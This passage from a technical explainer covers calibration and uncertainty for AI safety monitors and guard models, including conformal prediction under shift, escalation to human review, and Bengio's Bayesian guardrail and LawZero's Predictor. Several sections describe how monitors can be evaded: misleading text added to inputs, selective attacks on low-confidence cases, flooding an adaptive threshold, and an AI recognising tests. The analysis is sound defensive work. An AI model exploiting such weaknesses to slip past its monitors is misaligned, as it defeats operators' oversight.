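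Adding either version to an existing guard intercepted 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Both need a stream of prompts that another system has already identified as attacks, and they work best if the attacker keeps to one method for a while. Qian and colleagues also warn that a valid p-value for each prompt does not guarantee anything about the whole stream. Even an ordinary 1% limit on false alarms allows about 100 of them in 10,000 harmless cases.

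### Reweighting old cases

Once the operator knows that traffic has changed, they may be able to reuse the old calibration cases with new weights. Suppose 90% of the harmless calibration cases are short and 10% are long, and the threshold flags 0.5% of the short ones and 5.5% of the long ones. The overall false-alarm rate is 1%. If half the harmless traffic is now long, the rate rises to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3%. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by giving each short case a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each long case a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, then choosing a new threshold.

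This requires no labels if harmful cases are so rare that nearly all new traffic is harmless. It requires the right weights, and it assumes that the proportions of short and long cases may change but the monitor still scores each kind as it did before.

Leong estimated the weights by training a simple classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their internal representations in the safety classifier. The weights then adjusted prediction sets that could contain "safe", "unsafe" or both. Coverage is the share of prompts whose correct label is in the set, and the target was 90%. These are the results after a switch to paraphrased harmful prompts:

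| Safety classifier | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.0% | 19.5% |

DeBERTa's gain of 39 points was the largest in the study, and the other three barely improved. Their internal representations contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but there were only a few hundred prompts to learn from, so the simple classifier could separate old traffic from new perfectly. Every calibration case looked nothing like the new traffic and got the minimum weight of 0.1, which meant the weights no longer distinguished between calibration cases.

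Compressing the representations to 32 numbers fixed this in the cases Leong tested. On a collection of real jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models.

Even the successful results are hard to interpret. Leong's calibration prompts were all harmless and the prompts after the switch were all harmful, so the labels changed along with the text. Weighting is not designed for a change in labels, because harmless examples provide little information about how a guard scores harmful ones. Coverage also rises whenever a set contains both labels, but such a set gives the operator no verdict, so the case has to go to a reviewer. Leong did not measure how often this happened, so some of the gain may come from sending more cases to reviewers.

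### The same question with a different score

Weighting cannot help if the model starts to score the same cases differently. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) produced such a change with social pressure. They gave four open language models multiple-choice questions and used conformal prediction to choose sets of answers that contained the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated the sets on models answering alone, then tested them on models that also saw messages from supposed peers who all gave the same wrong answer.

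Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. It rose slightly when the peers disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer. The questions had not changed, so every weight based on them would equal 1 and leave the threshold as it was. The weights could also take the peers' messages into account, but an attacker can write new messages as soon as the defender has estimated weights for the old ones.

Hu and Su also found a worse failure, which an operator watching average coverage could easily overlook. They combined the four models into one predictor and let an attacker choose the 10% of questions on which the predictor seemed least confident. The attacker did not need to know the right answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while overall coverage only fell from 90.1% to 86.0%.

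Hu and Su then tested a rule that acts on an answer if it is the only one in the set and otherwise escalates to a human. The system acted on the wrong answer for 12.1% of the questions where peer pressure had changed the combined predictor's answer from right to wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B alone, the figure was 71.4%, even though that model had been the most confident before any peer pressure.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90%, but the system then acted without a human on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without pressure. The method also requires the defender to know which cases are under attack, and a defender who knew that could remove the misleading messages instead.

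This experiment used quiz questions and did not involve a safety monitor, but Ray's results suggest that monitors have a similar weakness. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, eight of eleven judges missed a larger share of malicious instructions, by 20 to 60 percentage points, when something short and misleading was added to the text they read and the instruction itself was unchanged.

If an operator could prove that no attack raises the miss rate by more than η, it could calibrate to a limit lower by η. For a limit of 5% on a single decision, η would have to be below 5 percentage points. The increases Ray measured were at least four times as large, and they came from one fixed addition not tailored to each judge.

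### Learning from new labels

If the operator learns the correct label soon after each decision, the threshold can adjust itself. Rolling risk control, an existing method that Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) discuss in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, changes the threshold after every case:

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (loss − ε)

The step size γ controls how quickly the threshold moves. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a harmless case that passes, and the limit ε is 1%. Each false alarm then raises the threshold by 0.99γ, and each correct pass lowers it by 0.01γ. These changes balance when one harmless case in 100 raises an alarm, so the long-run false alarm rate on harmless cases approaches 1% even if traffic keeps changing.

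The method does not guarantee a false-alarm rate for any particular day. The rate could be zero one month and 2% the next. Attackers might also exploit the adjustment by sending many harmless requests that look suspicious. The resulting false alarms would raise the threshold, making it easier for a harmful request to pass.

Timans and colleagues instead keep the threshold fixed and test continuously whether its error rate has become too high. Their test works like a series of bets that the rate is above the limit. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each labelled case, multiplies the stake by

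1 + λ × (loss − ε)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the label arrives. With ε = 1% and λ = 5, a correct decision multiplies the stake by 0.95 and an error multiplies it by 5.95. If errors occur exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 5.95 = 1, so the bets are fair. A series of fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The operator can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever doing so wrongly.

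If the true error rate rises to 5%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 75 labelled cases. A long period without errors delays the alarm because it shrinks the stake. After 100 correct decisions in a row, the stake is only 0.006, and the test would then need about 200 cases at the higher error rate. Smaller bets during such periods reduce this delay.

The test needs no assumption about how traffic changes, but it needs labels. For false alarms, these may cost little extra if reviewers already look at every flagged case. For missed harm, the operator has to pay to label a random sample of the cases that passed, since nobody normally reviews them. Suppose the acceptable rate of harm among passed cases is one in 10,000 and the true rate rises to one in 1,000. Even with the best possible bet size, the test would typically need about 2,100 labelled cases to detect the rise, and only about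 two of them would be harmful.

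## Ensembles of toxicity classifiers and limited human review

A company that moderates comments can usually afford to have people review only a small share of them. It can choose which ones based on a single classifier's score, or on how much several classifiers disagree, since disagreement may be a sign that a comment is unlike anything they were trained on. The second idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which bases each prediction on all the models that fit the evidence instead of only the best one.

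### Averaging over possible models

Training a neural network produces one setting of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well but might score an unfamiliar comment differently. Bayesian model averaging uses all of them. With θ for a setting of the weights and D for the training data, the probability that comment x is toxic is

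P(toxic | x, D) = ∫ P(toxic | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here p(θ | D) is the posterior, the plausibility of each setting after training. The integral is an average weighted by this plausibility.

A simple model such as linear regression can have an exact formula for its posterior, but a neural network has none, and its weights have too many possible settings to try them all. Even if each of 100 million weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 100 million combinations. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, call exact inference in large networks intractable. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a full posterior over a language model's weights out of reach in realistic systems.

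A deep ensemble replaces the integral with an average over a few networks, often five or ten, that developers train separately from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout averages several runs of one network with different parts disconnected. In Ventola and colleagues' tests, circuits could compute this average in a single pass. Both methods are rough approximations of the integral. An ensemble includes only the few models that training happened to produce, so their agreement does not prove that every plausible model would agree.

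### Ambiguous comments and missing knowledge

A classifier can be uncertain because people disagree about a comment, for example when it may be sarcastic. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as slang missing from its training data, and more data can reduce it.

An ensemble offers a way to separate the two, using entropy (H). For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives the standard formula for the epistemic part:

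epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

This is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much knowing the right member would, on average, reduce the uncertainty about the label. Here are two comments with the same average score:

| Comment | Members' scores | Average | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
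|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| B | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

All five members find comment A somewhat ambiguous. Each member is fairly sure about comment B, but one of them contradicts the rest.

In practice, estimates do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty as cleanly. In several of Rosso and colleagues' experiments, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, although more data should not make the cases less ambiguous.

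### When disagreement changes the decision

Suppose that leaving a toxic comment up does 10 units of harm and removing a harmless one does 4. For either comment, leaving it up does 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of harm on average and removing it does 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the operator should leave both up. If it has to decide immediately, only the average matters. Acting on the highest plausible estimate, 0.92, would be more cautious but would increase the expected harm.

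Suppose the operator can first run a check that reveals which member is right, perhaps by looking up an unfamiliar word. For comment B, there is a 4 in 5 chance that the answer is 0.02, in which case the operator leaves the comment up at an expected cost of 0.2. Otherwise the answer is 0.92, and the operator removes it at an expected cost of 0.32. The average expected cost is 0.224 with the check and 2 without it, so the check is worth running if it costs less than about 1.78. For comment A the check is worth nothing, because all the members give the same answer. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend that AI agents in general seek more information only when its expected value exceeds its cost.

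A human reviewer who always knew the right answer would save 2 on either comment, so disagreement among the classifiers would again make no difference. Disagreement matters when a check can supply missing knowledge but cannot resolve ambiguity, and when choosing which comments to label for future training.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, make a similar distinction in a moderation system that uses language models. The model can mark a case as having inconclusive evidence, perhaps because a video has no transcript, or as not covered by the policy. Cases with inconclusive evidence go to a senior reviewer, while gaps in the policy prompt changes to the guidelines.

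### The 2021 moderation benchmark

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether better uncertainty estimates help a moderation team. This was before large language models became common as moderators. They trained versions of BERT, an earlier language model, on Wikipedia discussions, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites, to measure their performance on unfamiliar text. About 9.6% of the Wikipedia comments and 2.5% of the news comments were toxic.

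The benchmark compared five methods: an ordinary BERT, Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, a deep ensemble of ten BERTs, SNGP, and an ensemble of SNGP models. SNGP changes BERT so that it approximates a Gaussian process, a type of model whose predictions become less certain for inputs further from its training data.

Simulated moderators could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and always gave the right label, while the model decided the rest. One policy sent moderators the comments with the highest toxicity score p, and the other sent those with the highest p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. For an ensemble, p was the average score, so comments A and B above would have had the same priority. The benchmark therefore did not test whether disagreement between ensemble members is a good reason for review.

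Kivlichan and colleagues call the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong the review efficiency. If moderators review a fraction α of all comments,

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + α × review efficiency

For example, if a model is 96% accurate and moderators review 1% of comments, and the model misclassified half of those, the combined accuracy is 96.5%. But accuracy is misleading when toxicity is rare. A classifier that called every news comment harmless would be about 97.5% accurate, better than the ordinary BERT's 96.3%. The main measure was therefore the AUROC of the model and moderators together.

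By this measure, sending uncertain comments for review consistently beat sending the highest-scoring ones. The gain was about 0.01, and on Wikipedia comments it was larger than the gain from any change of model. Review efficiency also rose by more than 30 percentage points in some settings. The model would already label a comment that scores 0.99 as toxic, and that label is probably correct, so a review rarely changes the outcome. If the scores are calibrated, reviewing a comment that scores 0.5 corrects an error half the time.

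The choice of uncertainty method made much less difference. The table shows results on news comments for models trained with ordinary cross-entropy, before any human review. The last column measures how well p(1 − p) identified the model's errors, and higher is better.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.780 | 0.0246 | 0.358 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.781 | 0.0241 | 0.371 |
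| Deep ensemble | 0.785 | 0.0242 | 0.348 |
| SNGP | 0.770 | 0.0253 | 0.366 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.775 | 0.0248 | 0.366 |

Despite using ten times the computation, the deep ensemble ranked comments only slightly better than a single BERT, and it was slightly worse at identifying its own errors.

When moderators could review a large share of the comments, sending them the highest-scoring ones became a more efficient way to find errors than sending the uncertain ones. Kivlichan and colleagues think this is because the models made more false alarms than misses, and moderators who start with the highest scores eventually reach those false alarms. Even then, the combined AUROC was higher when moderators reviewed the uncertain comments.

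### When missed harm costs more than a false alarm

Sending the comments nearest 0.5 is the right policy if both kinds of error cost the same. More generally, if reviewers are always right, a review saves the expected cost of the best automatic decision. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, calls this the expected decision risk:

min(cost of a miss × p, cost of a false alarm × (1 − p))

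It is highest where leaving a comment up and removing it have the same expected cost. In this table a false alarm costs 1.

| Probability of toxicity | Review saves, if a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 5 | If a miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.998 |
| 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a miss has a loss of 500, the system should remove a comment with p = 0.5 automatically, and reviewers can do more good by saving harmless comments with much lower scores from removal. But if only a moderator may remove a comment, every unreviewed comment stays up, and its expected loss is p times the loss from a miss. The best policy in that case is to review the highest-scoring comments first, which was the losing policy in the 2021 comparison.

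Yadav tested several policies on 142,658 comments from the same news-site collection. A cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text scored the comments. Yadav treated the share of human raters who called a comment toxic as the true probability that it was toxic. The penalty was 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. The penalties below are averages over all review capacities.

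| Comments reviewed first | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Raw score nearest 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Highest expected decision risk, calibrated score | 0.505 |
| Random | 0.546 |
| Calibrated score nearest 0.5 | 0.554 |

The raw scores did well by coincidence, because the model overstated toxicity so much that a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a true probability of about 0.24, not far from the ideal 0.167. Correcting the scores but still reviewing those nearest 0.5 was worse than choosing at random. An operator who recalibrates a monitor should therefore also check its escalation rule.

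Real reviewers also make mistakes and take longer over some cases than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much time and effort a review takes and on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error.

### Calibrating both kinds of uncertainty

All these rules need a calibrated probability, and an ensemble's average is not automatically calibrated. Temperature scaling of the average would treat comments A and B alike. *JUCAL* instead corrects the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For a yes-or-no question, let zₘ be the log odds of member m's score and z̄ the average of these log odds. The corrected score is

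average over members of logistic([z̄ + c₂(zₘ − z̄)] / c₁)

The constant c₁ works like a temperature, and c₂ widens or narrows the gaps between members. The method sets both by minimising cross-entropy on labelled data. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, comment B's score falls from 0.20 to about 0.125, while comment A's stays at 0.20. The correction can therefore change the order of cases, which temperature scaling of the average cannot do. It also qualifies the rule that only the average matters for an immediate decision, because labelled data may show that an average of 0.20 carries a different risk when members disagree than when they agree.

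The researchers tested *JUCAL* on six text-classification tasks, using language models of 17 million to 770 million parameters. On most datasets and measures, an ensemble of five models corrected with JUCAL did better than an ensemble of 50 with temperature scaling. In the larger ensembles, the epistemic estimate fell on all six tasks when the models had ten times as much training data, while the aleatoric estimate showed no consistent trend. This is how the two estimates should behave, but none of the experiments tested a current safety monitor.

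### Disagreement in larger models

Most current guard models are much larger than BERT, and Kirsch warns that disagreement between models can collapse as they grow. He split 24 image classifiers into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and compared the groups' average predictions. Larger groups disagreed less because averages over many members approach the same value. Their disagreement was also somewhat worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

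Kirsch suggests that a large network may itself behave like an ensemble, averaging over many internal parts. In small networks that read handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, even though accuracy barely changed. He recovered much of the disagreement by splitting one wide network into ten smaller ones. But in the same experiment, wider networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so less disagreement did not always make the estimates less useful.

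Rosso and colleagues found that the effect of size on disagreement depended on the method and the type of image network. Disagreement rose with size under one approximate Bayesian method, stayed roughly flat with Monte Carlo dropout on the same type of network, and fell with dropout on another type.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied language models directly. They measured loss, the cross-entropy of next-word predictions, and subtracted E, the part that no model could avoid. They then split the rest in two:

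average member's loss − E = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − E)

The first bracket is the part of the error that shows up as disagreement between the members, and combining their predictions removes it. The error in the second bracket remains after combining and can't be detected from disagreement. For example, if five classifiers all gave a new kind of attack a score of 0.02, and 60% of such requests were harmful, all five scores would be far too low even though the classifiers agreed.

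Both parts shrank as models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, the visible part was proportional to N^−0.162 and the invisible part to N^−0.240, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would have 31% less visible uncertainty and 42% less invisible uncertainty, so a visible share of 10% would rise to 11.7%.

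Kirsch, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, agree that members of an ensemble can disagree less as the models get larger, but they draw opposite conclusions. Kirsch worries that ensembles of larger models increasingly understate their epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that this uncertainty shrinks faster than the disagreement, so the disagreement reflects a growing share of it. Both may be right about the models they tested, since Kirsch's digit classifiers hardly became more accurate with width, whereas larger language models do predict text better.

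For language models, the newer study is the stronger evidence because it compares disagreement with an estimate of E, everything the models fail to predict. But nobody knows E exactly, and under some estimates the share of it that shows up as disagreement barely grows. The results are also averages over ordinary text, where a guard is least likely to encounter a new kind of attack.

Developers often build guards by fine-tuning existing language models, so guards with the same base model share most of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that two models that share the first half of their training have about 63% less visible uncertainty than independent models. The predicted reduction is 82% when they share 90% of their training. Pairs that differed only in small added modules, a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, had a quarter to a half as much visible uncertainty as pairs in which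 all the weights kept training from the same point. Five LoRA variants of one guard could therefore agree mostly because of their shared training.

### The evidence on current monitors

No published study seems to have tested whether deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout help current guard models or activation probes decide what to escalate. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) comes closest. It gave five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different instructions, such as to focus on harm or on free expression, and had them judge 1,000 online comments. The aim was to predict which quarter of the comments human raters disagreed about most. The split in the copies' votes predicted this with an AUROC of 0.66, and adding the similarity of their written reasons raised it to 0.72. When all five copies had the same instructions, the combined measure lost its advantage over a simpler measure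 of how much the reasons differed.

This shows that disagreement between models can help find contested comments, but not that it finds a monitor's serious mistakes. Yadav's results suggest that these are different tasks. The commercial model also answered six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult. Uncertainty across these answers identified the comments that divided human raters with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for uncertainty in the main answer. But using it to choose which comments to review gave an average cost of 0.542, almost the same as choosing at random.

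An ensemble of guards would also have to be worth the extra computation. In most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparisons, a single larger language model still predicted text better than an ensemble with the same total number of parameters. A fair test would therefore compare five guards with one guard five times as large, giving both the same number of human reviews.

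## The Bayesian guardrail of Bengio and colleagues

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, low estimates from most members can mask one member's prediction of serious harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that keeps a posterior over theories of the world and rejects an action if any theory still plausible given the evidence assigns it too high a chance of harm. In the final version, published in 2025, they prove that under certain conditions the highest risk estimate from any plausible theory is at least as high as the true risk, with a probability that the operator can choose.

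The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes ordinary safety tests as spot checks in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, published on his website. Such tests can reveal problems but can't rule them out, because real use may differ from the test and an AI system may recognise that it is being tested. He therefore wants a separate limit on the risk of each action, computed just before the system takes it.

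### A veto for plausible theories

A theory, in this proposal, is a full account of how observations arise, and it gives every possible action a probability of harm. Its posterior is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. Suppose that three theories are left, and that they disagree about one action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Posterior × harm |
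|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Moderate | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Pessimistic | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The products add up to 0.0144, which is the posterior average. The cautious estimate is the highest prediction from any plausible theory. It is 0.05 if only the optimistic and moderate theories count as plausible, and 0.9 if the pessimistic one does too.

These numbers can lead to opposite decisions. If the action is worth 1 unit and the harm would be a loss of 50 units, the average gives an expected loss of 0.72, so the action is worthwhile. An estimate of 0.05 gives an expected loss of 2.5, so the guardrail should reject it. If the posterior is right, the average is the correct probability of harm to compare with c/L under the usual rule, and rejecting the action gives up an expected 0.28 units. The argument for caution is that the posterior may be wrong, perhaps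 because the prior gave the true theory too little weight. If the pessimistic theory is true, the average understates the risk by a factor of more than 60.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps theory n if

P(theory n) ≥ α × [P(theory 1) + … + P(theory n)]

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. The most probable theory always qualifies. The moderate theory has 0.09 of the 0.99 that it and the optimistic theory share, so it qualifies if α is at most 0.091. The pessimistic theory qualifies if α is at most 0.01. At α = 0.05 the cautious estimate is therefore 0.05, and at α = 0.01 it is 0.9. At α = 0.1 only the optimistic theory remains, and the "cautious" estimate is 0.001, far below the average.

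### Independent and dependent observations

In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the true theory has a prior above zero and no two theories are identical, the true theory's posterior approaches 1 as data accumulate. The guardrail can then use the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this theory's harm estimate is never below the true risk.

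The proof takes one line. Let P\* and h\* be the true theory's posterior and harm estimate, and P′ and h′ those of the theory with the highest product. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

P\* × h′ ≥ P′ × h′ ≥ P\* × h\*

and dividing by P\* gives h′ ≥ h\*. In the table, this rule selects the pessimistic theory and gives an estimate of 0.9. But the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. If the pessimistic theory were true but an unlucky run of data had lowered its posterior to 0.0001, its product would be only 0.00009. The rule would select the moderate theory and estimate a risk of 0.05 when the true one was 0.9.

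An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory's posterior may then never approach 1. It is still unlikely to fall far below where it started, and this is enough for a guarantee. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any plausible theory

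for every action at every point in time.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.8. Both theories start with a probability of 0.5, so the inverse starts at 2. Heads would lower the true theory's posterior to 0.385 and raise the inverse to 2.6. Tails would raise the posterior to 0.714 and lower the inverse to 1.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected inverse after the flip is still 2. With other theories and data, the expected inverse may fall, but it never rises.

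By Ville's inequality, the inverse of the true theory's posterior, like the stake in the betting test for error rates, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of the prior. If α is below a twentieth of the prior, the true theory has at least a 95% chance of always staying in the plausible set, because the sum in the set's definition cannot exceed 1. While the true theory is in the set, the highest risk estimate in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

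Requiring more confidence makes the estimate more cautious. Suppose each theory in the table started with a prior of one third. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.0167. A value of 0.015 excludes the pessimistic theory from the plausible set, so the estimate is 0.05. For 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.0033, which includes the pessimistic theory and raises the estimate to 0.9. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that doesn't need a plausible set. It divides the highest product in the table by δ times the true theory's prior. This gives 0.54 at 95% confidence and 2.7 at 99%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

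The 95% is a share of possible histories, not of permitted actions. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) makes this distinction for a similar rule, under which a system acts only if every causal graph it still considers predicts a benefit. The paper's result limits the chance that the system both acts and does harm, but not the chance of harm once it acts. If a guardrail permitted an action in only 10% of histories and underestimated the risk in 5% of all histories, up to half of the permitted actions could be riskier than estimated.

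### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are on or off, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its active features that pay, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. There are few enough theories that a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

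The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at roughly the average reward of a typical best arm. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so it tends to favour the dangerous ones, much as a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 actions, and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and varied the threshold above which a guardrail rejects an action. One guardrail cheated by using the true theory.

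| Estimate used by the guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk (cheating) | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average at larger thresholds |
| Posterior average | None at low thresholds, frequent at larger ones | Generally lower than with the true risk at larger thresholds |
| Theory with the highest product | Few | Low |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few, even at larger thresholds | Low, because the guardrail rejects almost everything |
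| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths reduce it at a threshold of 0.1 |

With α in the middle of its range, the plausible-set guardrail behaved much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with the reverse. The simulation therefore does not show that caution leads to better decisions than averaging. It also favoured averaging, because the computer drew the hidden list from the same prior that the guardrails started with, which made the average calibrated by design. A test with a misleading prior would be more informative about the value of a veto.

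In a separate run without a guardrail, the researchers measured how often the cautious estimate exceeded the true risk. Every theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence would require α to be below 0.00005. At α = 0.1 the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimates at larger values of α nevertheless exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees.

However, for actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually made the estimate too low. The many overestimates came from safer actions, where an overestimate does nothing to prevent deaths. An operator who checked only the overall share of overestimates could miss that the guardrail was failing on the actions it was most important to reject.

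### LawZero's predictor

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. As of November 2026, LawZero was still developing Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate how likely statements are to be true without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a safety case for the system's central component, the Predictor. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

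The Predictor learns to approximate the posterior probability of a statement given a fixed dataset. Two features of its training are supposed to keep it honest. The dataset distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property the researchers call consequence invariance.

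A separate program decides whether to release each answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It also estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this estimate would lead to harm, so the program withholds the answer.

The formal rule withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold. A rise in the probability of harm from 25% to 50% triples the odds, as does a rise from one in a million to about three in a million. The rule treats these increases alike, although the first adds 25 percentage points of risk and the second adds about 0.0002, so it does not minimise expected losses.

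The new guardrail also removes the veto. It uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior average, so in the three-theory example it would start from 0.0144 rather than 0.05 or 0.9. Any extra caution has to come from a low threshold and a margin for the Predictor's errors.

### What the safety case proves

The main theorem of the safety case is about training. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which the researchers define by comparing two policies: releasing answers through the guardrail, and never answering at all. A predictor is dangerous if the first policy raises the log odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable limit. The theorem is

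chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the researchers sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C × R, and averaging over the bands shows that the overall chance of a dangerous predictor is also at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were 100, that chance would be at most one in 10,000.

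The safety case therefore depends mainly on the argument that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly. They expect R to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, which requires its guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages per user. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

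The theorem does not assume independence, and the researchers offer the figure only to convey the scale. But errors of this kind could easily have a common cause. A predictor that rated one manipulative style of conversation as harmless might be wrong about all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made that error, R would be at least about 1%. The researchers recognise a version of this problem when they say that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the errors that make them dangerous barely affect the training loss.

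The argument for a small C is that no training signal rewards harmful consequences, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This makes systematic selection for harm unlikely but does not give a value for C. The researchers suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

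They also give a simpler result for readers who doubt these arguments. With unlimited computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, so the system is safe if the exact posterior would be safe with the same guardrail. This result does not depend on C or R, but it does not guarantee safety when the Predictor is still far from the posterior.

Both results measure danger by the posterior rather than the real world, so even a perfect Predictor will underestimate a hazard if the dataset contains no sign of it. The safety case also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, adversarial prompts and the safety of agents built around the Predictor. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), research director Iulian Serban calls the system "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The theorem supports only part of that claim. It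 addresses whether the monitor might develop hidden goals, but not how accurately it would estimate the risk of another system's actions. The safety case contains no experiments that measure that accuracy.

### Where the guarantees can fail

All the guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those the system considers. Suppose half of all actions cause harm, but the only available theories put the risk at 30% and 70%. If 45 of the first 100 actions cause harm, the 30% theory gets a posterior of more than 99.9%. With α = 0.001, it is the only plausible theory, so the cautious estimate is 0.3 when the true risk is 0.5. A count of 45 or lower would occur about 18% of the time. Bengio and colleagues use a similar example to show that more data may not help, because the posterior can swing between two wrong theories forever.

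Bengio and colleagues reply that, with independent data, the posterior at least concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But those are the theories that predict the data best overall, and they may still be wrong about a rare harm. Their 2026 reply is to consider far more theories, allowing any causal model that somebody could describe in natural language, mathematics or computer code. This should include every known scientific model.

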